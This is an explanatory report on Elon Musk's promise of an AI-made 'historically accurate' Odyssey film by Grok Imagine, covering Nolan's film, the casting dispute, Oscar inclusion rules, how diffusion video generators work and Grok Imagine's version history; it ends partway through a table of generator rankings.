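# Elon Musk's promise of an AI-made Odyssey film

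## The poem, Nolan's film and Grok Imagine

In July 2026 Elon Musk, who heads the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, promised a full-length, "historically accurate" film of Homer's *Odyssey* by the end of the year, made by the AI video generator Grok Imagine. Italiano (2026), in *Elon Musk Threatening To Make His Own 'Historically Accurate' Odyssey Movie*, reported the promise on 22 July, five days after Christopher Nolan's film of the same poem opened in cinemas. Musk had attacked Nolan's film several times before its release, mostly over its casting. By early December the only known instalment of Musk's film was a seven-minute video, "Episode 1", which Grok Imagine's account on the social network X posted on 23 October. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film*, pointed out that the announcement didn't give the total number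 of episodes. Feature films usually run about 90 minutes or more, and Nolan's runs 173 minutes.

### Homer's poem

The *Odyssey* is an ancient Greek epic of 12,109 lines, divided into 24 books. Ancient readers credited Homer with both the *Odyssey* and the *Iliad*, an epic about the Trojan War. Most modern scholars think the two poems arose independently, and scholars still argue over whether Homer existed.

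Scholars usually date the poem to the eighth or seventh century BC, but nobody can date it exactly. One argument for the later eighth century is that the Greeks adapted their alphabet from the Phoenician one during that century. If the Homeric poems were among the first works written in it, the written text dates from roughly then. The stories are older. Singers had performed and reworked them for hundreds of years, composing aloud. The division into 24 books probably came long after the poem.

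The hero is Odysseus, king of the island of Ithaca, who spends ten years at the siege of Troy and another ten getting home. The poem starts near the end of the second decade, and its first four books follow his family while he is away. In his house, 108 suitors are eating his stores and pressing his wife, Penelope, to accept that he is dead and marry one of them. She has told them she will choose when she finishes weaving a shroud for her father-in-law, but every night she secretly unpicks the day's work. Odysseus's son, Telemachus, sails off to ask his father's old comrades for news of him.

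Odysseus himself appears in the fifth book, stuck on the island of Ogygia with Calypso, a nymph who has kept him there for seven years and wants to marry him. The gods make her let him go. A storm wrecks his raft, and he washes up among a hospitable people, the Phaeacians. At their table he tells the adventures that most people know the poem for: the one-eyed giant Polyphemus, the witch Circe who turns men into pigs, the visit to the dead, the Sirens, the monster Scylla and the whirlpool Charybdis. These adventures fill only books 9 to 12, and the audience hears them from Odysseus, who lies fluently elsewhere in the poem.

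The second half takes place on Ithaca. Odysseus comes home disguised as a beggar, reveals himself to Telemachus, and enters a contest that Penelope has set for her suitors. They must string her husband's great bow and shoot an arrow through a row of axe heads. Only Odysseus succeeds, and he then kills the suitors. Penelope accepts him only after testing him on a secret about their bed.

Two other women have small parts in the poem but figure prominently in the 2026 quarrel. Helen is the wife of Menelaus, king of Sparta, and her abduction to Troy set off the war. By the time of the *Odyssey* she is back in Sparta, where she and Menelaus receive Telemachus as a guest. Her sister Clytemnestra married Menelaus's brother Agamemnon, commander of the Greek army, and took part in his murder when he came home. She never appears in person, but other characters tell her story, which serves throughout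 the poem as a warning of what a returning husband might find.

### Nolan's film

Nolan, the British-American director of *The Dark Knight* and *Oppenheimer*, wrote and directed the film and produced it with his wife, Emma Thomas. Universal Pictures released it in the United States and the United Kingdom on 17 July 2026. It stars Matt Damon as Odysseus, Anne Hathaway as Penelope, Tom Holland as Telemachus, Robert Pattinson as the leading suitor, Antinous, Zendaya as the goddess Athena, and Charlize Theron as Calypso. Lupita Nyong'o plays both Helen and Clytemnestra, and Musk's complaints centre on her casting.

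The production cost $250 million, and Universal was spending about $125 million more on marketing, according to *Nolan’s 'The Odyssey' storms the box office* (Coyle, 2026). Filming took 91 days between February and August 2025, mainly in Morocco, Greece, Italy, Iceland and Scotland, with some work in a water tank on Universal's lot in Los Angeles. *Grok drops first seven minutes of AI-generated ‘Odyssey’* (bdnews24.com News Service, 2026) relays a count of six countries and a cast and crew of thousands. Other counts of the countries differ slightly, partly because the crew also shot in Western Sahara, a territory under Moroccan occupation. Filming there drew protests.

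Much of the film's reputation comes from its use of physical film and practical effects. It is the first feature shot entirely on Imax film cameras, which use a very large film format, and the crew exposed more than two million feet of stock. The Trojan Horse was a physical prop 36 feet tall. For Odysseus's ship, the production sailed the *Draken Harald Hårfagre*, a modern replica of a Viking longship. The Cyclops combined a full-scale puppet, animatronics and the actor Bill Irwin. To make the cannibal giants look enormous, Nolan put seven-foot stuntmen opposite five-foot doubles. The film also uses digital effects from the company DNEG, which worked on about 400 shots, added digital patches to the Cyclops, and built a mostly digital six-headed Scylla.

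None of this was generative AI, and commentators had begun to treat that as a selling point before Musk made his promise. "He's an analog man in a digital AI world," the box-office analyst Paul Dergarabedian told Fortune (2026), and he thought audiences found this very appealing. Nolan himself said of AI, in a remark that bdnews24.com repeats, that he had never seen a technology "so completely rejected by the public".

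Nolan also changed the story. His gods act mainly through storms and other natural events, and his Odysseus feels deep guilt for what the Greeks did at Troy. At the end of the film, Odysseus hands the throne to Telemachus and goes into exile with Penelope, whereas in Homer he remains king and makes peace with the suitors' families.

Critics mostly loved the film. Rotten Tomatoes had gathered 517 reviews, 94% of them favourable, and audiences in CinemaScore's exit polls gave it an A. The National Board of Review and the American Film Institute both named it one of the ten best films of 2026. Most of the dissent came from people who know the poem well. Emily Wilson, whose 2017 translation Nolan had studied, thought the film lacked psychological and political depth and stripped Odysseus of his resourcefulness. The classicist Mary Beard missed the humour and the sex. In *Time*, Stephanie Zacharek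 called it an "eye-glazing dud". These were serious objections to Nolan's handling of Homer, but they had little to do with Musk's.

Coyle reported on the Sunday that first estimates put the film's opening weekend at $264.1 million worldwide, including $124.5 million from the United States and Canada. A day later, the studio's parent company, NBCUniversal, lowered those figures to $263.8 million and $123.5 million in *Christopher Nolan's The Odyssey Tops the Global Box Office* (2026). By either count, it was Nolan's best worldwide opening. Imax screens accounted for $51.8 million of the first estimate. Of that, $6.3 million came from just 41 screens, the only ones that could show the film in Imax's 70mm format.

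By late October the worldwide total had reached $1.79 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. It has since passed $1.8 billion (GamesRadar+, *After making $1.8 billion, Christopher Nolan's epic The Odyssey returns once again*) and stood at about $1.806 billion in early December. That makes it Nolan's most successful film and the highest-grossing R-rated film ever (in the United States, under-17s need an adult with them to see an R-rated film). Fuster (2026) reported in *'The Odyssey' Will Return to Theaters, Including Imax 70mm, in December* that Universal planned to put it back into 1,000 theatres that month, including Imax and 70mm screens. The start date is 11 December, so Nolan's film will be playing again in the weeks when Musk's deadline arrives.

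### Who owns Grok Imagine

Musk's AI business is now called SpaceXAI. He started it in 2023 as xAI, and its main product was a chatbot, Grok. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network that Musk had bought as Twitter in 2022 and renamed in 2023. Musk controlled both companies at the time of the deal. In 2026 xAI was itself bought by SpaceX, which Musk had founded in 2002.

SpaceXAI makes Grok, which answers questions in text, and Grok Imagine, which generates images and video. Grok Imagine can turn a written description or a picture into a short video with sound. It was released to the public in 2025 and last updated in July 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez writes, and it can produce video at up to 1080p, the resolution of an ordinary high-definition television.

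Musk made his promise on a network that SpaceX owns, about a product that SpaceX also owns, so the July post was at least partly advertising. SpaceXAI made Episode 1 with Wonder Studios, a young company that specialises in AI production, and the director Dev Walker.

### How a video generator works

A user begins with a prompt, a written description of what should be on screen, such as sailors tying a bearded man to the mast of a wooden ship under a dark sky. The generator returns a clip, one continuous piece of video from a single run. The standard method in the field is diffusion, in which the program starts with pure random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and removes it a little at a time until a moving picture remains. Companies seldom publish the full design of a commercial generator, and Grok Imagine's may differ from the usual one in places.

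It can do this because of how engineers train it. They collect a vast number of videos with captions and spoil each one with noise, sometimes lightly and sometimes until nothing is visible. In one common recipe the spoiled version is

(1 − t) × clip + t × noise,

where t is a number between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the clip is clean, and at t = 1 only noise is left. A neural network receives the spoiled version, the value of t and the caption, and has to estimate the difference between the noise and the clean clip. The engineers compare its estimate with the right answer, adjust the network slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times.

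To make a new clip, the generator runs the recipe backwards. It fills the whole clip with noise, so that t is 1, and gives the network the user's prompt in place of a caption. The network estimates the difference, the program subtracts a small fraction of it, and t drops a little. They repeat these steps until t reaches 0, which takes dozens of rounds.

The network removes the noise in many small steps because a single big step would produce a blur. Countless clips could match the same starting noise, and the network's first estimate is in effect an average of them all. Each small step rules some of them out. Broad shapes such as the horizon and the hull tend to settle early, and fine details such as the strands of the beard settle late. Different starting noise leads to a different clip, so the same prompt can give a good result once and a poor one the next time.

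The prompt steers the process by association. Many systems make every estimate twice, with the prompt and without it, and then exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the words more closely. A request for a Bronze Age ship pulls the picture towards whatever the training videos showed under similar captions, because the network has no catalogue of such ships to consult. For ancient Greece, those videos presumably include plenty of older films.

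Video also contains a lot of data. Ten seconds at 1080p and 24 frames a second comes to about 1.5 billion numbers, three for the colour of each pixel in each frame, so generators work on a compressed version. A typical scheme takes a block eight pixels wide, eight high and four frames deep, and replaces its 768 numbers with 16. The generator removes noise from this compressed version, and a separate network, the decoder, then turns the result back into full frames.

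The network processes all the frames of a clip together, comparing each part with every other part across the whole clip. This keeps the man's face the same from the first second to the last. But a clip twice as long needs four times as many comparisons, so a single run usually produces seconds of video rather than minutes. The next run starts from new noise, and nothing carries over from the last one unless the user supplies it, for example as a reference image that sets how a face or a costume should look.

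Video generators produce sound in one of two ways. Some remove noise from the soundtrack and the picture in the same process, so the image of a wave and the sound of its crash form together. Others finish the picture first and pass it to a second model, which produces matching speech and effects. The user can then keep the finished clip or reword the prompt and try again.

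## Musk's objections to Nolan's casting

As late as 2024, Musk was calling Nolan "awesome" and praising *Oppenheimer*, according to Oligarch Watch's *Elon Musk’s descent into racist absurdity*. He already disliked the Oscars' diversity rules before he objected to Nolan's casting. Business Today's *'Not best with...'* (2025) reported in March 2025, when Nolan was still in the early weeks of filming, that Musk wanted nominations to depend only on who was best.

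Nyong'o joined the cast in November 2024, but the studio said little about her part for more than a year. In January 2026 reports spread on social media that she was playing Helen. One X user objected that Helen was "fair skinned, blonde" and so beautiful that men started a war over her. The user wrote that making this premise "incoherent" through casting was an insult to the author. Musk replied, "Chris Nolan has lost his integrity." *Why is Elon Musk taking aim at Christopher Nolan's casting decisions* (Mouriquand, 2026) includes the exchange, and *Elon Musk Attacks Christopher Nolan for Casting Lupita Nyong'o* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reproduces Musk's post with the date 31 January. Some later coverage wrongly attributes the word "insult" to Musk.

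### The posts of May 2026

On 12 May *Time* published a profile in which Nolan confirmed that Nyong'o plays both Helen and Clytemnestra. Matt Walsh, a conservative commentator at the Daily Wire, wrote on X that "not one person on the planet" really thought Nyong'o was the most beautiful woman in the world. Walsh added that Nolan knew people would call him racist if he gave such a role to a white woman, and called him "technically talented but a coward". Musk replied to Walsh with "True".

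He posted several more times that day, as TheWrap's *Elon Musk Questions Lupita Nyong’o’s Beauty in Reignited Crusade Against ‘The Odyssey’* (2026) recounts. He called a meme mocking Elliot Page, a transgender actor in the film, a "banger". He replied "Troy is an epic movie" to a user who planned to rewatch *Troy*, the 2004 film with Brad Pitt, instead of seeing Nolan's. When another user asked why directors were so keen to "race swap white characters", he wrote, "He wants the awards", which The Washington Times (2026) read as a reference to the Oscars' diversity standards.

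Musk complained about the film more than a dozen times in roughly a week, according to The A.V. Club's *World's richest film bro very mad at Christopher Nolan*. IBTimes UK's *'DEI Lies'* quotes two of the angriest posts. In one, Musk accused Nolan of having "desecrated the Odyssey" to become "eligible for an Academy Award". In the other, he demanded to know who had added "DEI lies" to the Oscar rules (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). He was still sharing posts about the film aboard Air Force One, on the way to China with Donald Trump's delegation.

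Musk's post "Chris Nolan is an anti-White racist" is hard to date. *Elon Musk Says Grok Will Make an AI ‘Odyssey’ Film* (Ritman, 2026) dates it to March, but it also gives March for his reply "He wants the awards", which is from May.

Some conservative commentators also objected that the film had no Greek actors in major roles, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026). Musk wrote "True" under a post that called Nolan "racist against Greeks and their heritage". The American writer Eric Metaxas, whose father came from Greece, accused Nolan of "sacrilege". A Greek reader might well mind that Hollywood keeps filming Homer without Greeks, but Musk is a poor spokesman for that grievance. He had just recommended *Troy*, whose stars weren't Greek either, as Spitfire News pointed out, and he didn't object to the casting of Matt Damon and Anne Hathaway, who aren't Greek.

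The Daily Beast's *Marvel Director Slams Musk’s ‘Worthless’ Take on ‘The Odyssey’* quotes Musk calling Page's casting "one of the dumbest and twisted things I've ever heard". Page plays Sinon, the Greek who, in later tellings of the war, tricks the Trojans into accepting the wooden horse. For months, though, people assumed that Page was playing Achilles, the greatest of the Greek warriors, who is dead by the time of the *Odyssey* and appears only as a ghost. The critics therefore spent weeks objecting to a decision that Nolan never made, though the jokes about Page's gender hardly depended on the role.

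### The replies

Alec Baldwin posted a picture of Nyong'o on Instagram with a caption addressed to "Dear Elon", saying that "she is the most beautiful woman in the world". The Standard's *Fury after Elon Musk questions Lupita Nyong'o's role in new film* reported the post in Kenya, where Nyong'o grew up. According to ANI's *Musk: Grok Imagine to Make 'Historically Accurate' Odyssey Film* (2026), Whoopi Goldberg said on the talk show *The View* that Nyong'o already counts as one of the world's most beautiful women, and recommended "looking in a mirror" to anyone concerned about other people's looks. Neither reply was much of an argument, but Walsh had made a claim about every person on the planet, so two people who disagree are enough to disprove it. *People* magazine had also put Nyong'o at the top of its "most beautiful" list in 2014.

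Nyong'o responded in *Elle* on 21 May. "This is a mythological story," she said. She supported Nolan's intentions and thought it right that the cast was "representative of the world". She said she was not spending her time "thinking of a defense", because the criticism would exist whether or not she engaged with it. TheWrap's *Lupita Nyong’o Responds to Racist ‘Odyssey’ Backlash* and Us Weekly's *Lupita Nyong'o Reacts to Don Jr., Elon Musk Backlash Over 'Odyssey' Casting* both quote these remarks, and the Us Weekly article also names Donald Trump Jr. among her critics.

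Nolan said he wanted this particular actress. TVOvermind's *I Was Absolutely Desperate* quotes him as saying he had been "absolutely desperate for her to do the part", and he admired how effortless she made it look. In *Time* he defended another disputed choice, casting the rapper Travis Scott as a bard. He said the story came down through oral poetry, which he considers "analogous to rap", as The Washington Times (2026) reported a day before its article on the awards post. He also told *Time* that he wanted "the best version of the ancient past", much as his science-fiction film *Interstellar* had imagined the best version of the future. That is a looser aim than reconstructing the Bronze Age.

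Nolan sounded less patient by 10 July, when he told the *Telegraph* that arguments before a release are "always irrelevant" because nobody taking part knows what the film is yet. Gay Express' *Christopher Nolan Dismisses Backlash At Elliot Page’s Casting In The Odyssey* (2026) reports the interview, in which he also compared the backlash with the reaction when he took over Batman. This is a fair answer to the people who were angry about Achilles, but a weaker one on Helen, because Nolan had confirmed that casting himself two months earlier.

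### The argument from Homer's text

The critics have a better argument than Walsh's. They can grant that Nyong'o is beautiful and that Helen probably never existed, and still say that the poem describes Helen's appearance. Homer calls her "white-armed", though he never says she is blonde. On this view, a director adapting a poem should keep the characters as the poet described them, so a dark-skinned Helen would be the same kind of mistake as a two-eyed Cyclops. Her looks would also deserve more care than most characters' because her beauty is the reason for the war.

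Defenders mostly answered the demand for historical accuracy rather than the argument from the text. Mouriquand cited the myth of Helen's birth, in which Zeus takes the form of a swan and mates with Leda, and Helen hatches from an egg. The Nightly asked how a character born from an egg could have a historically accurate appearance. This works against anyone who demands historical accuracy, but the argument from the text still stands, because a film that gave the Cyclops two eyes would get Homer wrong even though the Cyclops isn't historical either.

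A stronger reply is that the plot depends on the Cyclops's single eye but not on the colour of Helen's arms. Odysseus escapes by blinding that eye, which wouldn't work if the Cyclops had two. The war needs a woman whom everyone in the story finds supremely beautiful, whatever the colour of her arms. Someone who wants every epithet on screen can still consistently object, but that standard would condemn a great many adaptations and would also apply to Nolan's other changes. His Calypso, for instance, is not a goddess. New Lines Magazine says she keeps Odysseus on her island by feeding him the lotus flower, a drug from a separate episode of the poem. A reader concerned about fidelity to Homer has more reason to object to that change than to the casting of Helen, though nobody outside the production could have known about it in May.

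Several defenders also cited as a precedent Orson Welles's casting of Eartha Kitt, a Black American singer and actress, as Helen on the Paris stage in 1950. No Film School's *The Internet is Wrong About the Oscars’ Diversity Rules and 'The Odyssey'* identifies the play as *Time Runs*. The play was a version of the Faust legend, in which Helen is a vision summoned by magic, so it is of limited use in a dispute about fidelity to Homer.

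### Did Nolan need Nyong'o for the Oscars?

Musk's claim about the awards is easier to test, because the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which gives the Oscars, publishes its rules. Since the 2024 ceremony a film has had to meet two of four inclusion standards to compete for Best Picture. The Academy's governors approved inclusion standards for films released in 2026 too, according to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *AWARDS RULES AND CAMPAIGN PROMOTIONAL REGULATIONS APPROVED FOR 99TH OSCARS®* (2026), and set 12 November as the last day to send in the form. The four standards, in the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Representation and Inclusion Standards*, come to this:

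- Standard A is about what appears on screen. One lead or significant supporting actor from an underrepresented racial or ethnic group is enough. So is a main story centred on an underrepresented group, or a wider cast (leaving out the actors entered for Oscars) in which at least 30% come from two or more such groups. The groups include women, LGBTQ+ people and disabled people as well as racial and ethnic minorities.
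- Standard B is about the crew. The Academy lists 14 senior jobs, from director to hairstylist, and at least two must go to people from underrepresented groups, one of them from a racial or ethnic minority. Alternatively, six people from such minorities can hold other key jobs, or 30% of the whole crew can come from two or more underrepresented groups.
- Standard C is about training. The company that distributes or finances the film can offer paid apprenticeships and internships to people from these groups, or the companies behind it can offer them training and work in crew jobs.
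- Standard D is about the film company's own staff. It needs at least two senior executives or consultants, from at least two underrepresented groups, working on development, marketing, publicity or distribution. One of them must belong to a racial or ethnic minority.

Standards C and D don't mention the cast. IBTimes UK explains that a studio that meets both does so for all its films and can enter any of them for Best Picture. Even a film with an entirely white and male cast could qualify this way, according to a *Variety* analysis relayed by No Film School. The standards apply only to Best Picture, so Nolan could have competed for Best Director, and his actors for the acting awards, without the film meeting any of them. Musk's phrase "eligible for an Academy Award" was therefore wrong even on the strictest reading of the rules.

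Nolan had reason to know this, because he had already won Best Picture under the rules that Musk says forced his casting decision. *Oppenheimer*, which had a mostly white cast and Universal as its distributor, won at the 2024 ceremony. When the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences first announced the standards, it said they would become compulsory at that ceremony. Even if Universal had wanted to rely on Standard A, it didn't need Nyong'o, because casting Zendaya as Athena or Himesh Patel as Odysseus's second-in-command could probably have satisfied it.

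The political scientist Bethany Lacina and the undergraduate Ryan Hecker, both at the University of Rochester, applied a draft of the standards to the 51 Best Picture nominees from 2016 to 2021. Using cast and crew details from the film database IMDb, they found that 31 of the films met Standard A and 42 met Standard B. They couldn't check every route to eligibility, but were "reasonably confident" that all 51 could have qualified, including the 20 that didn't meet Standard A.

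The Oscar eligibility figures offer Musk only uncertain support. In the first year the standards were compulsory, 265 of the 321 films that qualified for the Oscars were eligible for Best Picture. Poland, who discusses *Variety*'s report of these numbers, notes that the other 56 may have failed the standards or may never have sent in the paperwork. The forms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which, and they can't see which standards Universal claimed for *The Odyssey*.

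"He wants the awards" could mean only that Nolan hoped a diverse cast would please the voters. This milder claim is a guess about his motives, which the rules can't refute, but the success of *Oppenheimer* gives it little support. In his post about eligibility, Musk made a more definite claim, which was almost certainly wrong.

### After the release

According to Ritman, Musk stopped posting about the film for a few days after it opened. Italiano (2026), in *'The Odyssey' Cast Members That Elon Musk Was All Worked Up About*, put the combined screen time of Nyong'o and Page, the actors he had attacked, at about ten minutes, roughly 6% of the film. The NPR review carried by WNYC, *Thrilling but uneven, 'The Odyssey' is a homecoming for Christopher Nolan*, nevertheless picked out Nyong'o's "fiercely defiant" Helen as one of the film's striking performances.

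The record opening made it hard to argue that the casting had put off the general public. Some of Nolan's critics had told people not to pay for the film, but this had no visible effect on ticket sales. Ticket sales couldn't settle whether Helen should look as Homer describes her, and the argument continued. According to a Forbes article of 21 July, linked in Raw Story's *'Low odds'* (2026), conservatives were by then fighting one another over whether the film was biblical or woke. That evening, Musk returned to the subject and promised an *Odyssey* of his own.

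## Earlier forecasts and the growth of Grok Imagine

Musk predicted that Grok would make films months before he objected to Nolan's Helen. On 5 October 2025, he announced version 0.9 of Grok Imagine, five days after OpenAI released a rival generator, Sora 2. The next day he wrote that Grok would make a film that was "at least watchable" before the end of 2026 and "really good movies in 2027", according to Ganguly in *Grok will make a watchable movie before the end of next year*. His forecast didn't mention Homer and accompanied a post he shared from X Freeze, a popular account that had praised Grok's "realistic movie scenes".

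Musk therefore set the end-of-2026 deadline before his quarrel with Nolan and attached the *Odyssey* to it later. His October forecast was also much more cautious, because he predicted only a watchable film, with no set length or subject, and expected good ones a year later. The July promise kept the deadline and added a length, a subject and a standard of accuracy.

The video generator was only a few months old when Musk made the forecast. Grok couldn't make video as recently as July 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Aims For 'Historically Accurate' AI-Generated Odyssey Movie*. Version 0.9 could produce sound as well as pictures, and Musk advertised that it made a video in under 15 seconds. IBTimes UK describes a demonstration he shared, a reworked scene from *Iron Man* in which missiles marked "Grok" destroy targets with labels such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It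 showed that the tool could imitate the look of a Hollywood film, but copying the staging of a finished scene is much easier than planning a new one.

### Version 1.0

On 13 November 2025 Musk promised 15-second clips and "much improved sound" by the following week. A tester posted a 15-second battle scene on 20 November and wrote that users would soon be able to choose 6, 10, 12 or 15 seconds, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Imagine Unveils 15-sec Clips As A Tester Posts Game-Like Scenes* (2025). Whether Musk kept his promise depends on whether access for one early tester counts.

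Most users apparently waited much longer. The company, then still called xAI, launched version 1.0 on 2 February 2026 and presented 10-second clips, 720p resolution and better audio as new features. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives 10 seconds as the limit on Grok's website and app. Only developers could request 15-second clips, through the API, which lets other software use the generator.

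The company also announced that people had made 1.245 billion videos with Grok Imagine in the previous 30 days, or about 480 per second. Most were presumably short and casual. TechSpot (2026) describes a more ambitious one by Dogan Ural, the company's "creative ambassador", who joined several clips into a 50-second film about an android that plays the cello. TechSpot also reports that lip movements still didn't match the speech very well in the company's own demonstrations. Another user, Oliver Campbell, liked the results but found that a fast scene "gets very messy at 10 seconds".

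Version 1.0 did very well in independent comparisons. The testing firm Artificial Analysis shows people two videos without naming the generators and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes into Elo scores, the rating system that chess players use. On the usual Elo scale, a generator that is d points ahead of another should win this share of their comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

At launch, Grok Imagine 1.0 ranked first at Artificial Analysis for making video both from text and from a starting picture. LM Arena, a similar site, also ranked it first for video from a starting picture, with 1,400 points to 1,395 for Google's Veo 3.1. The two were practically level, since a five-point lead means winning about 50.7% of the time. LM Arena ranked it fourth for video from text, only nine points behind Veo 3.1.

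Grok Imagine was also cheap. Developers paid $4.20 per minute of video, as *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports, while a preview of Veo 3.1 cost $12 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro cost $30. But Grok took 110 seconds on average to produce a video in Artificial Analysis' tests, nearly three times as long as the fastest competitor in the comparison. xAI published nothing about how the generator worked or was built.

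Version 1.0 was released during a scandal, as eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026) noted. In late 2025, X users began using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. TechSpot cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of about three million revealing images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. X introduced safeguards against sexualised images of real people, but many users reportedly got round them. Several countries responded with investigations or bans, and by February the European Commission was also investigating X.

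After OpenAI decided in March 2026 to discontinue Sora, Musk wrote that the next version of Grok Imagine would be "epic" and that "We are doubling down", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026). He had also committed to 1080p video by April. In June, RCTV still listed 720p as Grok's maximum and described the better resolution as overdue. 1080p arrived on 31 July, about three months late. The delay was modest for the software industry, but it concerned a single feature that other companies already offered, and Musk would allow himself only about five months for a whole film.

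### Version 1.5

Reports disagree about the release date of version 1.5, partly because the company released it in stages. AI/ML API's *Grok Imagine Video vs Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview* lists an identifier for the preview that ends in "2026-05-30", and Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* also dates the release to May. That probably explains the reports of a launch on 31 May. The public announcement came on 3 June, according to both Blockchain News and The Free Press Journal, so that is the best date for the launch. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the preview was at first for developers only. The company opened it to ordinary users on its website and apps on 16 June, according to xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026).

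In June, version 1.5 could only animate a still picture. The user supplied the picture and described how the camera and the people should move, and the generator produced the video together with speech, sound effects and background noise. Clips could last from 1 to 15 seconds, at 480p or 720p, according to Pika's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5*. A faster edition produced a six-second clip at 720p in about 25 seconds, compared with more than 40 for the previous model.

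Version 1.5 costs twice as much as the older model. xAI's *grok-imagine-video* price page lists the older model at $0.07 per second at 720p, or $4.20 a minute, the same as at the launch of 1.0. xAI's *grok-imagine-video-1.5* page lists the new model at $0.14 per second, or $8.40 a minute. *Elon Musk’s xAI-generated Iliad trailer takes a swipe at Nolan’s Odyssey* reports that version 1.5 went to the top of Artificial Analysis' ranking for video made from a starting picture, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

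### The June trailers

On 4 June, a day after the announcement of version 1.5, Musk used it in the argument about Homer, posting a 40-second "Iliad (Troy) trailer" with burning cities, warships and battlefield speeches. It drew more than 18.4 million views, according to Greek Reporter's *Elon Musk Fuels Odyssey Casting Debate With AI Trailer* (2026). All the trailer's heroes are white. Musk didn't mention Nolan's film in the post, but the previous month's complaints made the connection clear.

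The trailer also shows the Greeks building the Trojan Horse, which doesn't appear in the *Iliad*. That poem ends earlier, with the funeral of the Trojan prince Hector, and Homer tells the story of the horse in the *Odyssey*. Musk's "(Troy)" partly excuses the addition, and the 2004 film he had recommended in May also combines the two stories. Still, it is an odd choice for a trailer that some online commentators welcomed as a more traditional treatment than Nolan's.

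The X account Heavy Pulp, which had made the trailer, wrote that it had been fun to do. Musk replied, "Want to make a full movie?" Heavy Pulp answered that it was already in. This exchange, almost seven weeks before the July promise, is the earliest known sign that Musk wanted a full-length film of this kind.

The second trailer, for the *Odyssey* itself, came out in mid-June. It lasts more than two minutes and imitates a Hollywood epic of the 1970s, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk predicts Grok will start to challenge Hollywood*. It opens with a concept board, a page of notes and pictures setting out the intended style, including the look of 35mm film. A bloodied helmet lies on a sandy battlefield, chariots charge, and a grieving warrior makes a speech on a rocking ship. Teslarati, a website that mainly covers Musk's companies, counted 36 shots and called them "meticulously consistent".

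On 17 June Musk shared the company's post about how the trailer was made and added, "Full movies by the end of this year". Tomorrow's World Today (2026) reproduces both posts. Musk no longer used the word "watchable" or distinguished between tolerable films in 2026 and good ones in 2027. He was now talking about several films, though he still hadn't named one.

Heavy Pulp and David Thompson, both credited with the trailers in press reports, are the same maker. The 16 June announcement names Thompson as the *Odyssey* trailer's creator and gives @heavypulp as Thompson's account. Press reports describe Heavy Pulp both as a studio and as a digital artist. Thompson may have had help, since Greek Reporter refers to a team, but the company credits nobody else.

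It is harder to establish how much of the work Thompson did by hand. The company's phrase, "entirely with Grok Imagine 1.5", identifies the tool but not the labour involved. In June, version 1.5 couldn't start from text alone, so each clip needed a still image, which Thompson must have made, generated or chosen. Someone then had to describe the movement, pick the usable clips and edit them together. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* notes that making a video that matches an idea usually takes many rounds of rewording, regenerating and comparing. The company's written announcement doesn't give Thompson's hours or the number of discarded clips, and without those figures no one can tell from the trailer how long a feature would take.

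A trailer is also the easiest kind of film to make this way. Thirty-six shots in a little over two minutes average about three and a half seconds each, well within the limit for a single clip. A trailer can also jump from a battle to a ship without explaining how anyone got there. Tomorrow's World Today praised the steady faces and matching sound, but doubted that the same methods could supply the story and pacing needed to hold an audience for 90 minutes. Story and pacing depend on writing and editing as much as on the generator, so a better version of Grok Imagine would only partly answer this objection.

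### The July update

When Musk made the July promise, Grok Imagine still lacked several features that a long film would need. xAI added many of them about ten days later, on 31 July, in *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026). Users could now supply up to seven reference images for one clip. One image might fix a character's face and another a room, so users could change either while keeping the other. They could also supply a voice reference to keep a character's voice the same from scene to scene. The update added 1080p video and let users start from text alone, though Grok still made an image first and then animated it.

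Some of these features couldn't be combined. Video made with reference images was limited to 720p, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to the company's instructions for developers. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels. Users of the API had to choose between 1080p and the most direct way of keeping a face the same from shot to shot. They could get round this by preparing a matching still for every shot and animating each one at 1080p, but that took more work. Developers could choose up to three preset voices for a clip but couldn't upload their own recordings, and only "trusted partners" in the United States could use the voices at all. The company could lift these limits for its own film.

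Cost is unlikely to delay that film. At the 1080p price of $0.25 per second, 90 minutes of video costs an outside customer $1,350. If the makers discarded 19 of every 20 clips, the cost would be $27,000, about 0.01% of the cost of Nolan's production. SpaceXAI owns the generator and pays only its running costs. Salaries for the people who write, choose and edit would quickly exceed the cost of generating the video.

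Two later updates dealt with consistency. In August SpaceXAI released Image 2.0, a still-image generator that can make characters, locations and props separately in a matching style. The company presented this as a step towards full video production, according to DataNorth AI's *SpaceXAI releases Grok Imagine Image 2.0*. On 5 September it gave all users a new version of its video agent, a program that interprets a request and runs the generators itself. Basenor's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) quotes the announcement, which claimed that the agent "excels at connecting multiple shots together with greater continuity". A film needs that continuity, but Basenor, a Tesla accessories shop that also publishes news, had only the company's claim and a preview clip as evidence.

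### Grok Imagine's rivals

By late August, other generators had overtaken version 1.5. Artificial Analysis then ranked the leaders as follows for video with sound made from a starting picture:

| Generator | Company | Elo score | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 1,191 | $9.07 |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | 1,184 | $7.80 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Google | 1,182 | $6.00 |
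| Grok Imagine 1.5 | SpaceXAI | 1,111 | $8.40 |
| HappyHorse-1.1 | Alibaba | 1,106 | $9.90 |

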